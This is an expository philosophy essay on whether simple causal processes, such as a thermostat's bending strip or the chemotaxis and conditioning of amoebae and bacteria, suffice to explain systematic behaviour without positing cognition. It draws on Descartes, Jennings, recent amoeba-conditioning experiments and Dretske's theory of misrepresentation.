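# Is Causal Sensitivity Enough to Explain Systematic Behaviour?

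## What does the argument claim?

An amoeba is a single-celled organism, with no nerves or brain, that crawls by pushing out temporary extensions of its body. On the bottom of a laboratory dish, it moves toward the end that is rich in nutrients, or away from an end that is toxic. *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett describing the case this way in 2009. A thermostat does something comparable with fewer parts. In the older kind, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. When the strip bends far enough, it closes a switch that turns on the heater.

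We can explain a thermostat's behaviour by the bending of its metal strip, without mentioning thought, and chemistry seems to explain an amoeba's behaviour in the same way. Such cases suggest that where a simple causal process accounts for a systematic response, there is no reason to posit a perception, a belief or any other cognitive state behind it. This sounds like common sense for amoebae, but it is contentious for bees, human beings and language models. Even in the easy cases, the argument depends on words whose meaning can change partway through.

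### The terms

Causal sensitivity is a system's disposition to change its state or behaviour when some feature of its surroundings changes. In this sense, an amoeba is sensitive to certain chemicals, a thermostat to temperature, and iron to damp air, which makes it rust. Causal sensitivity is therefore very common, and we can learn little about a system from this property alone.

Systematic behaviour varies with circumstances in a regular, predictable way. The amoeba turns round when the nutrients are moved to the other end of the dish, and the heater comes on again when the room cools. This differs from what philosophers call the systematicity of thought. Jerry Fodor, Zenon Pylyshyn and others argued that anyone who can think one thought can also think thoughts with a related structure. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (Calvo, Martín and Symons 2013) uses the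 example that anyone who genuinely understands "Carnap likes Quine" can also understand "Quine likes Carnap". An amoeba can behave systematically without this ability.

A cognitive state is an inner state, such as a perception or a belief, that helps explain behaviour by what it represents. A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The requirement that error be possible makes this definition restrictive. Suppose a householder leaves a candle under the thermostat in a cold room, and the heater stays off. One might say that the thermostat's strip misrepresents the room as warm. One might also say that the strip responded correctly to its own temperature and that only the householder made a mistake. If this second description leaves nothing out, the strip has a shape that depends on temperature but represents nothing. The same question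 arises for an amoeba that crawls towards a useless chemical. It may be wrong about where the food is, or it may merely have met a molecule that triggers its usual reaction.

Researchers disagree about how little a state can do and still count as cognitive. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) adopt Pamela Lyon's definition, which counts as cognition any information-processing mechanism by which an organism becomes familiar with its environment, values it and interacts with it productively to meet needs such as survival. By that definition, the amoeba's chemistry may already be cognition.

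Understanding requires more than representation. It means grasping what one responds to, or what one's response means, not just producing the right response. A thermostat produces the right response without grasping anything about warmth. A creature might likewise perceive food accurately without grasping what food is or why it matters.

Still, it is easy to talk as if the thermostat had a cognitive state. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, shows how we could say that the thermostat noticed that the room had dropped below 65 degrees, wanted it back at 65, and closed the switch because it believed that this would warm the room again. Dennett allows this and calls it taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. But in a passage that Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*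 (2011), Dennett treats whether a thing is an intentional system as a pragmatic matter, to be decided without asking whether it really has beliefs. The usefulness of the vocabulary therefore leaves open whether the thermostat has a cognitive state in the sense just defined.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The amoeba's response to food is systematic.
2. A causal process that involves no cognitive state suffices to produce that response.
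3. We should not posit states that we do not need in order to explain a response.
4. So we should not posit a cognitive state behind the amoeba's response.
5. The same holds for any systematic response, in any system, wherever a causal process of this kind suffices.

Step 1 is an observation that few would dispute. Step 2 could mean that biologists have traced the route from chemical to movement in the amoeba and found nothing cognitive on it, or only that some process without cognition could produce movements like these. The first claim is much harder to establish. If it is true, we hardly need step 3, since we already know what moves the amoeba and that it is not a cognitive state. The second claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open which process the amoeba actually contains, so the argument has to rely on the preference for simpler explanations to rule out a cognitive one.

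That preference is called parsimony, and its best-known form in the study of animals is Morgan's canon, an 1894 rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one will do. Step 3 does not specify what the states would have to be needed for. A state might be unnecessary for producing any single movement and still be useful for explaining what many movements have in common. Bennett makes this point about an animal that seeks food in many different ways, triggered by different sensory inputs. He doubts that physiology would reveal anything common to those episodes but absent from behaviour unrelated to food. The explanation "It is looking for food" does unite them. A simple thermostat has only one route from cold to switch, so a belief or desire would have nothing to unify. How closely the amoeba resembles the thermostat depends on facts about the amoeba, which calling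 both of them simple does not establish.

Another reason for caution about the comparison is that what we find obvious about thermostats may not carry over to cells. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, describes the sensing of even very simple organisms as "proto-cognitive", because they use it to keep themselves alive, seeking some states and avoiding others. He takes this to be more specific than either sensitivity to stimuli or computation. A thermostat regulates a room for somebody else's comfort and does nothing to maintain itself. This difference does not make the amoeba a thinker, since its sensing is only proto-cognitive.

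Step 5 matters most in the wider debate. It is a conditional about what to conclude about a bee if a process without cognition is enough for what the bee does. We have to find out separately for each bee, or at least for each task, whether such a process is enough.

René Descartes gave an early version of the argument in the seventeenth century. The scholastic philosophers of his day, who followed Aristotle, credited animals with a "sensitive soul" that accounted for their sensation and movement. Descartes thought the arrangement of their organs was enough to explain both. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, reconstructs his case in steps close to those above. Mechanical causes suffice to explain what animals do, including behaviour that looks reasoned, and we should eliminate entities that explain nothing, so we should eliminate animal souls and,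 with them, all animal consciousness. Descartes did not take animals' impressive skills as evidence against this conclusion. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* translates a passage in which he remarks that a clock is only wheels and springs, yet measures time more exactly than we can. He exempted human beings on two grounds, which Hatfield sets out in *Animals*. The first is that people put words together to declare their thoughts, whereas a parrot only utters the sounds. The second is that people have reason, a "universal instrument" that serves in all kinds of situations, whereas an animal that does one thing better than we do fails at many others. Hatfield follows the majority reading, that Descartes denied animals all feeling, though some scholars dispute it.

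### Three different conclusions

Step 4 is advice about what to put into an explanation. People who accept it tend to restate it as a claim about the amoeba, and there are at least three such claims:

- Cognition is not needed for this behaviour.
- This behaviour is no evidence of cognition.
- Cognition is absent.

Step 2 alone implies that cognition is not needed. If a process without cognition suffices to produce the behaviour, then the behaviour can occur without cognition, and this conclusion does not require an appeal to parsimony.

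Behaviour that can be explained without cognition may still be evidence of cognition. Suppose your neighbour's heater comes on nine nights in ten when she is at home, and one night in ten when she is away and has turned the thermostat down. One evening you hear it start. The thermostat is enough to explain the sound whether or not she is at home, but the sound is still good evidence that she is, because it is nine times as likely if she is. In the same way, behaviour is evidence of cognition if it is more likely with cognition than without, and that can be true even if the behaviour could happen without cognition. For the amoeba the two probabilities may well be about equal, if the chemistry would carry it to the food just as reliably in either case. But that needs its own argument, and the answer may differ for other creatures and other behaviour.

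The claim that cognition is absent goes further again. Descartes held that when people fall, the sight of the coming fall makes them throw out their hands to protect their heads, through the nerves and without any act of will. If he was right, the movement doesn't require thought and perhaps isn't evidence of it either, but the person falling still has a mind. A mechanical explanation of one response shows at most what produced that response. Newman reads Descartes's own tests as showing that a piece of behaviour is mechanical, but not, by themselves, that the creature lacks reason. Newman adds that studying the causes of a creature's behaviour could not rule out a consciousness that causes nothing. In *A Brute to the Brutes?*, Cottingham makes the general logical point that being able to explain a thing's movements by mechanical principles does not strictly entail that it has no soul.

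Descartes knew the difference between calling an entity unnecessary and denying that it exists, but he sometimes moved from one to the other anyway. In January 1642 he advised his follower Regius, who was in trouble at the University of Utrecht for openly rejecting "substantial forms", the inner natures, including the souls of animals, that scholastics used to explain how things behave. In the *Correspondence*, Descartes tells Regius that he should simply have called the forms unnecessary, since his audience would then have rejected them unprompted. In the reply he drafts for Regius, Descartes argues that declining to use such entities is very close to not accepting them, because people accept them only because they believe natural effects cannot be explained otherwise. He ends the reply by rejecting them outright.

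This inference is better than it may look, but it does not fully support Descartes' conclusion. If the only reason to believe in something was that we needed it to explain something else, and we no longer need it, then we have no reason left to believe in it, but we still have no reason to believe that it does not exist. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes a "razor of silence", which leaves an unneeded cause out of the account, from a "razor of denial", which says that there is no such cause. Velasco, reviewing Sober's book, compares the difference to that between agnosticism and atheism.

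By February 1649 Descartes was more careful. He wrote to the English philosopher Henry More that we cannot prove that animals think, and that he did not think we could prove that they don't, "since the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts". He then argued that they probably don't. One of his reasons was that worms, flies and caterpillars more probably move like machines than have immortal souls. Anyone who starts with such a low estimate can reasonably move from "no evidence" to "probably absent". But the conclusion then depends on the estimate, and Descartes set it so low because he believed that whatever thinks has an immortal soul. A reader who does not share that belief needs another reason to think cognition improbable in a worm.

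### What "merely causal" can mean

People often summarise the argument by saying that the amoeba's response is merely causal. The phrase suggests a contrast between causes and cognition. Descartes could draw that contrast because he recognised two sources of bodily movement, a mechanical one and an incorporeal soul. For him, tracing a movement wholly to the bodily mechanism showed that the soul had no part in it.

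Most philosophers of mind today cannot draw the distinction that way, because they hold that cognitive states are themselves causes. On their view, if a woman takes an umbrella because she believes that it is raining, this "because" is as causal as any other. Godfrey-Smith describes one form of this view, functionalism, which has been popular since at least the 1970s. According to functionalism, a physical system has mental states in virtue of how its inner states are causally connected to sensory input, to behaviour and to one another. In human beings, states of the brain play those roles. A complete account of the woman's nervous system would list cells firing and muscles contracting, and need not include the word "belief". If functionalism is right, she still has the belief, because some of the items on that list are the belief under another description.

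So a full chemical explanation of an amoeba's movement does not yet count against cognition, since on this view a full physical explanation of the umbrella would not either. The argument depends on a contrast between causal processes that involve representation and those that do not. Calvo and colleagues illustrate it with a wolf's digestion and hunting, which are both causal from beginning to end. We can explain how the wolf's stomach digests the prey without mentioning what any state of the stomach is about, but to explain how the wolf stalked the prey, we seem to need states that are about the prey.

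Given this contrast, step 2 is the claim that a causal process involving no representation is enough for the amoeba's response. This is more demanding than the claim that chemistry explains the response, because defending it requires knowing what happens inside the cell between a chemical reaching its surface and its body moving, and explaining why none of that amounts to representing food.

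## How does a single cell respond systematically?

Biologists have traced how chemicals guide movement most completely in *Escherichia coli*, a swimming bacterium that lives in the gut. It has no nerves but reliably finds its way towards food, and researchers know the main steps well enough to ask whether the process involves anything cognitive. They know much less about how an amoeba does the same thing.

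### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*E. coli* is about two micrometres long and swims by rotating several long, helical filaments called flagella, each with a small motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments wind into a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. It then sets off again in a more or less random direction.

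In a chemical gradient, the concentration of an attractive chemical rises steadily in one direction. An *E. coli* cell tumbles less often while the concentration around it is rising, so runs that happen to point up the gradient last longer than runs that point down it. This difference in run length produces chemotaxis, or movement along the gradient, without the cell ever steering towards food.

A simplified example in one dimension shows how well this works. Suppose the cell swims at 20 micrometres a second along a narrow tube and is equally likely to head either way after a tumble. Runs up the gradient last 2 seconds on average, and runs down it last 1 second. An average upward run then covers 40 micrometres and an average downward run covers 20. One run of each kind leaves the cell 20 micrometres further up after 3 seconds, which is a drift of about 6.7 micrometres a second. In general,

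drift = speed × (time up − time down) / (time up + time down),

where the times are the average lengths of runs in the two directions. If they are equal, the drift is zero and the cell merely wanders. Allowing a tenth of a second for each tumble lowers the drift only to about 6.3. Ignoring tumbles again, the cell would move about 400 micrometres towards the food in a minute, or 200 times its own length, although half its runs pointed the wrong way.

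The cell detects that the concentration is rising, and so tumbles less, by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. The present concentration alone isn't enough, because at any given point it is the same whichever way the cell is swimming. The bacterium is also too short for comparing its two ends to help much. Researchers can show that the cell compares concentrations over time by quickly mixing swimming bacteria into a uniform solution that contains more of the attractant. The cells almost stop tumbling for a while, even though there is no gradient to follow, and then return to their usual rate.

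The comparison depends on two chemical reactions that run at different speeds. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind attractant outside the cell and control an enzyme inside it, CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate attached diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so the signal soon fades unless CheA renews it. When more attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, and within a fraction of a second less CheY carries a phosphate and the cell tumbles less often.

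Without a second, slower reaction, a cell in rich surroundings would rarely tumble, even while swimming away from the food. In this reaction, the enzyme CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Methyl groups make CheA more active, which offsets the effect of the attractant. CheB works mainly when CheA is active, so when the attractant rises and CheA becomes less active, CheB slows down too. Methyl groups then build up over the next few seconds until CheA returns to its usual level of activity. When the attractant falls, the process reverses.

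The number of methyl groups therefore roughly matches the concentration the cell met a few seconds earlier. The rate of tumbling depends on the mismatch between this trace and what the receptors are binding now. Biologists call the trace a memory, and it is one in the sense that a past event has left a mark that affects present behaviour.

Someone who says that a causal process is enough to explain how *E. coli* behaves can point to that process. Each step is a molecule binding, a phosphate group moving from one molecule to another, or a motor reversing. One might still say that the methyl groups represent the earlier concentration, but whether they do depends on what representation requires, and listing more reactions would not settle that.

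### How an amoeba climbs one

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba about ten micrometres across. It crawls towards cyclic AMP, which starving members of the species release and which draws them together. The cell is large and slow enough to compare concentrations at different points on its surface at the same time. De la Fuente and López (2020), in *Cell Motility and Cancer*, outline how the gradient leads to movement. Receptors on the surface detect the gradient and pass the signal to proteins inside, which amplify the difference between the two sides. The asymmetry then spreads to the cytoskeleton, the network of filaments that gives the cell its shape, and the filaments push out a protrusion.

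In one common model of the comparison, each receptor that binds the attractant quickly produces an activator that stays close by, and more slowly produces an inhibitor that spreads through the whole cell. The inhibitor settles at a level set by the average attractant concentration over the cell's surface. Filaments grow on the side facing the source, where there is more activator than inhibitor, but not on the far side, where there is more inhibitor. A concentration difference of a few per cent between front and back can be enough. An amoeba that works this way can find its direction from current concentrations alone, whereas the bacterium needs some record of past ones.

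This account is much less complete than the one for *E. coli*. De la Fuente and López call cell migration a fundamental unsolved problem of biology, involving thousands of molecules whose interactions are not well understood. They say the molecular processes behind an amoeba's response to an electric field are poorly understood too. Researchers have found only chemistry and mechanics so far, and it would be surprising if the remaining steps involved representation, but those steps have not yet been examined.

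Chis-Ciure and Levin regard the same movements as intelligent. They define intelligence as efficiency of search, measured by how much longer a random walk would take to reach the goal. They estimate that a *Dictyostelium* cell travels 100 micrometres, ten times its own length, in about 100 seconds, while a cell moving at random would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as a random walk.

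The calculation is useful for comparing performances but explains little about what produces them. Anything that biases movement in the right direction will beat a random walk, including the methyl groups of *E. coli*. The figure also depends on distance, because a random walker's travel time grows with the square of the distance, while that of a cell crawling steadily towards its goal grows only in proportion to it. Over twenty cell lengths, the same amoeba would do 300 to 400 times better than chance with no change in its abilities. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that their measure does not automatically amount to cognition in the demanding sense their critics have in mind.

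### Forced movement or trial and error?

Biologists argued about such movements long before anyone understood the chemistry. At the beginning of the twentieth century, the physiologist Jacques Loeb explained them as tropisms, a term from the study of plants, some of which turn their leaves until light falls on them evenly. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, describe how Loeb and his students extended the idea to algae and animals. Light, an electric current or a chemical gradient acts more strongly on one side of the organism, and the imbalance makes it approach or retreat. On this view, the stimulus forces the movement, as wind turns a weathervane.

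The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings studied the same kinds of organism and thought their behaviour was more variable than this. When *Paramecium*, a single cell that swims by beating hair-like cilia, meets a harmful chemical, it backs off, turns towards a fixed side of its own body wherever the chemical is, and swims forward again, repeating this until the way is clear. Jennings called this trial and error. The runs and tumbles of *E. coli* work similarly, so he was right that a cell can reach a good place without any force turning it in that direction. But *E. coli* also shows that trial and error can be as mechanical as a tropism.

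Jennings's observations of *Stentor roeseli* were harder for Loeb to explain. *Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to a surface. When Jennings disturbed one repeatedly, it bent away, then changed the beating of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and left. Its response changed even though the stimulus stayed the same, so something inside the cell must have changed. Jennings took care to rule out fatigue. Loeb's tropisms were fixed, unlearned responses to a stimulus, so they could not explain the sequence.

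Later specialists largely dismissed Jennings's finding because an attempt to reproduce it failed. Gershman and colleagues point out that the experimenters had used a different species of *Stentor*, and that recent work with the species Jennings used has supported his finding. They think biologists were less critical of the failed replication because it gave the result people expected of a single cell.

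According to Gershman and colleagues, Jennings looked for mechanisms, as Loeb did, and believed that those in animals were elaborated forms of the ones in simpler organisms. But he also remarked in his 1906 book *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* that if an amoeba were a large animal that people met every day, they would attribute hunger, desire, pleasure and pain to it on the same basis as they do to a dog. He thought that talking this way would help them predict what it did.

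We would probably attribute desires to an amoeba if it were the size of a dog. This might mean that we underrate amoebae because they are small, or equally that we are quick to see desire in anything large enough to watch. Amoebae and dogs pursue food in similar ways, but a dog also does many things that an amoeba does not. Jennings did establish with *Stentor* that the present stimulus is not always enough to explain a cell's response, and that one may also have to know what has happened to the cell before.

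### Can an amoeba be conditioned?

Learning looks like a more serious challenge to the claim that no cognition is involved. In Pavlov's classic procedure, a dog hears a bell when it gets food and later salivates at the bell alone. Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus, because the dog responds to it without training, and the bell the conditioned stimulus. This is associative learning, in which pairing events changes behaviour. Simpler kinds of learning involve no pairing. In habituation an organism responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, and in sensitisation it responds more, as Gunawardena explains in *Learning Outside Brain*.

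The difficulty in any conditioning experiment is to show that pairing the two stimuli caused the new response. Food or a shock alone may make an animal more responsive to everything, including the stimulus it was paired with. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* mentions an experiment in which a *Paramecium* came to avoid a vibration after the experimenters had paired the vibration with electric shocks. The experimenters had not ruled out this kind of false conditioning.

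The American psychologist Beatrice Gelber faced a similar problem in the 1950s. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture of *Paramecium*, coating it on every third trial with the bacteria they eat. Afterwards, more cells clung to a clean wire than before. Cells that had met only a clean wire showed no such change. Her critic Donald Jensen replied that the bacteria might have made the cells more inclined to cling to things, perhaps by releasing carbon dioxide. Gershman and colleagues, who recount the dispute, think critics dismissed her work too readily. Gelber also found that the trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark, which suggests that they were responding to light from it rather than to traces of bacteria. In her later work, the effect lasted up to 12 hours.

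The best-known recent experiments used *Amoeba proteus*, a large freshwater amoeba. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) used two responses that the cells have without training. In a sufficiently strong electric field, practically all of them crawl to the negative pole, the cathode. Most also crawl towards nFMLP, a peptide that bacteria secrete and that may therefore indicate food. The researchers put the peptide at the opposite pole, the anode, and switched on the field for 30 minutes. They then kept the cells that had gone to the anode in clean medium for five minutes and put them in a new chamber with the field but no peptide, where most went to the anode again.

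In *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with *Amoeba proteus* and two related species, *Metamoeba leningradensis* and *Amoeba borokensis*. The main results were very similar.

| Condition | De la Fuente and colleagues, *Amoeba proteus* | Carrasco-Pujante and colleagues, three species |
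|---|---|---|
| Field alone, untrained cells | 50 cells, practically all to the cathode | 181 cells, 96% to the cathode |
| Peptide alone | 50 cells, 86% towards the peptide | 232 cells, 75% towards the peptide |
| Field, with peptide at the anode | 180 cells, 53% to the anode | 458 cells, 55% to the anode |
| Field alone, cells that had gone to the anode | 85 cells, 82% to the anode | 217 cells, 78% to the anode |

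In the 2019 experiments, the new behaviour wore off after 20 to 95 minutes, with an average of 44. That average covers only the cells that stopped heading for the anode while the researchers were watching. The true average may well be longer, because 43 cells in the first test were still heading there when the 30 minutes ended. In the 2021 study, the average was 40 minutes.

In a 2019 control by De la Fuente and colleagues, all 50 amoebae previously exposed to the peptide without the field went to the cathode when the field was switched on. When the researchers swapped the poles, 58% of 50 trained cells still headed for the anode, now at the opposite end, so they were not just returning to a place. Carrasco-Pujante and colleagues ran the most informative control in 2021, giving 55 amoebae both stimuli at once but putting the peptide at the cathode. In the field alone, 98% of these cells then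 went to the cathode, and none clearly went to the anode. Exposure to both stimuli together is therefore not enough to reverse the response, because the effect also depends on which pole the peptide was at.

The researchers tested for conditioning only in cells that had already gone to the anode, and those cells may have been unusual from the start. This is unlikely to be the full explanation. In both studies, the cells that went to the anode in the later test made up more than a third of all those exposed to the combined stimuli, so the proportion would be at least that high even if every untested cell had gone the other way. At most a few per cent of untrained cells went to the anode. Carrasco-Pujante and colleagues found some populations that ignored the field or went to the anode without training, but they gave cells a five-minute test in the field beforehand to catch this.

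So the experience probably changed the cells, but the change may not have been an association between the anode and food. Every cell that passed the test had also spent half an hour crawling towards the anode. Crawling against the direction the field usually drives it may alter how a cell responds to the field, whatever made it crawl there. The control with the peptide at the cathode does not separate these explanations, because those cells crawled to the cathode. To separate them, one would have to get amoebae to the anode by some means unconnected with food and then test them in the field alone.

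De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledged that the combined exposure might simply switch some cells into a different way of migrating. They also wrote that they could not strictly claim classical conditioning because they had not run the full set of controls.

The 2021 study is a larger replication, but many of the same researchers took part in both studies. *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a separate laboratory in Leipzig, though for a different ability. The researchers exposed 21 amoebae to four regularly spaced pulses of blue light, which slows the flow of material inside the cell. When the fifth pulse was due but did not come, the flow slowed by more than 20% in 19 of the 21 cells. Only five cells had slowed that much in one period before the first pulse, and eight in another. The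 flow did not slow significantly across the sample when the sixth and seventh pulses were due. Mueller and colleagues call the slowing at the fifth pulse anticipation, but a chemical rhythm that the pulses started, and that soon died out, would produce the same result. Under either interpretation, the experiment does not show whether an amoeba can associate an electric pole with food.

Loy and colleagues are more sceptical of the whole field. In a 2021 review cited by Chis-Ciure and Levin, they found that the evidence for associative learning in single cells, including *E. coli* and *Paramecium*, had clear limitations and that some of it failed to replicate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that replication is hard partly because learning can be very specific to a species. The history of *Stentor* supports this, but if learning is that specific, a failed replication is difficult to interpret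 because researchers can always blame the choice of organism.

### Does learning show that cognition is involved?

If the amoebae really did associate the anode with food, their behaviour is not just a set of fixed reflexes. But a process without cognition might still have produced it. *E. coli* retains a trace of its past for a few seconds, and we can describe that trace completely in terms of methyl groups. A trace that lasts 40 minutes and depends on two stimuli would need different chemistry, but perhaps nothing else.

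Nobody yet knows what that chemistry is. De la Fuente and colleagues say it is too early to describe the mechanism, though they mention bacterial methylation among several known forms of molecular memory. One can therefore claim only that some process without cognition could produce the conditioned amoeba's behaviour. Anyone who denies that the amoeba has cognition must still appeal to parsimony, which was hardly necessary for *E. coli*.

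The weaker claim is easy to support. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* points out that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, including those of an artificial neural network, so associative learning need not require nerves. Researchers have also studied simpler forms of learning. Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, explore how minimal genetic circuits could produce habituation and sensitisation in a single cell, and Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, model habituation in the slime mould *Physarum*.

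Conditioning has appeared in simulations of gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes whose products raise or lower one another's activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin (*Synthese* 206:257) illustrate this with a figure based on *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence* (Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin, 2025). One input to the simulated network represents the food in Pavlov's experiment, another represents the bell, and the activity of a third element represents salivation. At first, stimulating the "bell" does not affect the output. After both inputs are stimulated together, the "bell" alone produces a strong response.

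A hypothetical circuit much simpler than theirs could produce a conditioned response with just two genes, R and M. R produces the response. It switches on whenever the food signal is present, or when the bell signal is present and M is already on. M switches on when both signals arrive together, and its own product then keeps it on. Before training, M is off, so the bell signal alone has no effect. After a single pairing, M is on and the bell signal alone activates R. If the two signals arrive at separate times, M stays off, so the circuit also passes the test for false conditioning. Unlike the amoebae, it never loses the conditioned response, but letting the product of M slowly break down could fix that.

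People who think cognition is widespread can welcome this result. If psychologists take such a change as evidence of learning in a dog, it seems arbitrary not to call the same change in a network learning. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that nobody has drawn a clear line between conditioning and cognitive processes. They quote the bee researcher Lars Chittka, who notes that the nerve circuits behind simple associative learning can also support basic rule learning.

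A sceptic can welcome the invented circuit just as readily. In it, M is on or off, and R follows. We can predict everything the circuit will do without supposing that it expects food or takes the bell as a sign of anything. The sceptic concludes that if conditioning can happen there, it doesn't prove cognition in an amoeba, and perhaps not even in a dog, whose mind we would have to establish from its other behaviour.

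The two sides agree about what happens in the simulation. One side assumes that conditioning is a cognitive achievement and concludes that the network has some cognition. The other assumes that the network has no cognition and concludes that conditioning does not require it. Both inferences are valid, and more simulations would not help us choose between the assumptions.

The disagreement is also partly about what a claim of cognition means. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat it as a claim about which methods work on a system. For them, calling the network a learner means that researchers can usefully study and control it with the tools of behavioural science. The simulation is good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence that any state of the network represents food. M can be on when no food is coming, but we can describe that without calling it a mistake, just as we could with the thermostat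 and the candle.

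## What must a state do to count as cognitive?

The dispute about conditioned amoebae depends on where cognition begins. Until we know that, we cannot judge step 2 of the argument, the claim that a process without cognition is enough for the amoeba's response. The proposed criteria range from one that every living cell meets to one that much of human vision fails.

### Keeping oneself alive

The most generous criterion comes from the approach that Pamela Lyon named "biogenic" in 2006. Its supporters start from what cognition does for an organism and look for the same thing in simpler creatures, whereas "anthropogenic" approaches start from human abilities such as belief and planning. Sims's *A Continuum of Intentionality* describes two branches of the biogenic approach. Some theorists point out that an organism is a physically improbable arrangement that would soon break down if it stopped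 regulating things like its temperature, oxygen and energy. They count whatever capacities guide that regulation as cognition. Others follow the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who define life as a process in which a system continually produces itself and its own boundary. They hold that this process is already cognition, so even a motionless amoeba has it.

Biogenic theorists draw the line so low mainly for an evolutionary reason. Human cognition developed out of simpler capacities, so they expect it to differ from them in degree, and they think researchers who make human belief the standard will miss what the simple and complex cases have in common. In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer argue that cognitivism, which likens natural cognition to the workings of a digital computer, cannot explain what cognition is or does.

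An amoeba passes this test easily because it detects chemicals and uses them to reach food, while a thermostat fails because it does nothing to keep itself going. Biogenic theorists would still count the amoeba as cognitive if we had a complete chemical account of it, since they would take that account to explain how its cognition works.

But this verdict doesn't establish that the amoeba has a cognitive state as defined at the start, one that helps explain behaviour by what it represents. Some biogenic researchers don't appeal to representation. Paco Calvo and other researchers who study plants treat perception as part of a loop that controls adaptive behaviour, and Sims notes that their account leaves out accuracy altogether. If the amoeba is cognitive only in this sense, it may still have no state that represents food. One could then call the amoeba cognitive and also accept step 4, that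 we should posit no cognitive state behind its response.

Critics complain that the word "cognition" now covers too much. A blog post, *Do bacteria think*, imagines someone who notices that what some ants do in their nest resembles baseball, and calls it "ant baseball". The name is harmless until somebody draws conclusions about the ants from the rules of baseball. Likewise, calling chemotaxis cognition is harmless unless it leads us to credit the bacterium with things we know from human beings, such as expecting or wanting. *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive* (Colaço 2022) summarises a related charge from critics of plant cognition, who say its defenders conflate cognition with mere information processing.

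Sims answers by reintroducing representation. He accepts that cognition requires intentionality, or being about something, but he thinks intentionality comes in degrees. He measures the degree by how far into the future a state's content reaches. A state that prepares an organism for what it will meet in the next few seconds has weak intentionality. A person planning next year's holiday has states with strong intentionality, and she can use the concepts in them when the things they concern are absent. Sims adds that even if every organism has some weak intentionality, not everything an organism does is cognition. When a current sweeps an amoeba downstream, for instance, the amoeba's movement is not cognitive.

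This deals with the worry that everything an organism does would count as cognitive. It is less clear that a state is about anything because it affects what happens later. An alarm clock set at night is in a state that determines what will happen eight hours later, and few people would say that the clock represents the morning. Sims can reply that the amoeba's states help to keep it alive, whereas the clock's state does nothing to keep the clock in existence. That is a real difference, but he still has to explain why serving a need gives a state content that could be wrong.

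### Having a function and failing at it

The American philosopher Fred Dretske offered an explanation in the 1980s. He began with indication, which is roughly what a reliable sign does. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, illustrate it with the fossil of a Megalosaurus thighbone unearthed in 1676. The bone's size and shape determined the fossil's, so we can learn about the bone from the fossil. But the fossil cannot misrepresent the bone. If someone mistakes the surrounding rock for part of the fossil and concludes that the animal was bigger than it was, the mistake is theirs. Causal sensitivity provides indication of this kind, which on Dretske's view falls short of representation because it leaves no room for error.

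Dretske used biological function to explain how a state can misrepresent. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals survive and reproduce, so a heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function. Similarly, if natural selection favoured a sensory state because it indicated food, then the state has the function of indicating food, and it misrepresents when it occurs without food present. On this account, a state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition, and explaining this function does not require assuming a mind.

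Dretske's best-known example is a marine bacterium containing tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line it up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacterium swims down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to it. A bar magnet held nearby in the opposite orientation can make it swim up into that water and die. de Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, quotes Dretske's 1986 remark that this "appears to be a plausible instance of misrepresentation".

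Whether the magnetosome misrepresents depends on its function. If its function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, the magnet makes it misrepresent. If its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, it is accurate even beside the magnet, although the bacterium dies. Evolutionary history does not clearly favour either function, because the two conditions occurred together in the water where the bacteria evolved. It is similarly unclear whether an amoeba misrepresents when it crawls towards a bacterial peptide with no bacteria nearby.

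Dretske replies, as de Sá Pereira recounts, by comparing the bacterium to a speedometer that registers how fast the axle turns. If the wheels turn ten times a second and the tyres are two metres in circumference, the car is doing 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour, and the dial shows 72. If the tyres are replaced with ones 10% bigger and the wheels turn at the same rate, the car does about 79, but the dial still shows 72. The speedometer still registers the rotation correctly, but we count the reading as an error because the device represents speed by way of rotation. Dretske thinks the bacterium can likewise represent low oxygen by way of magnetism.

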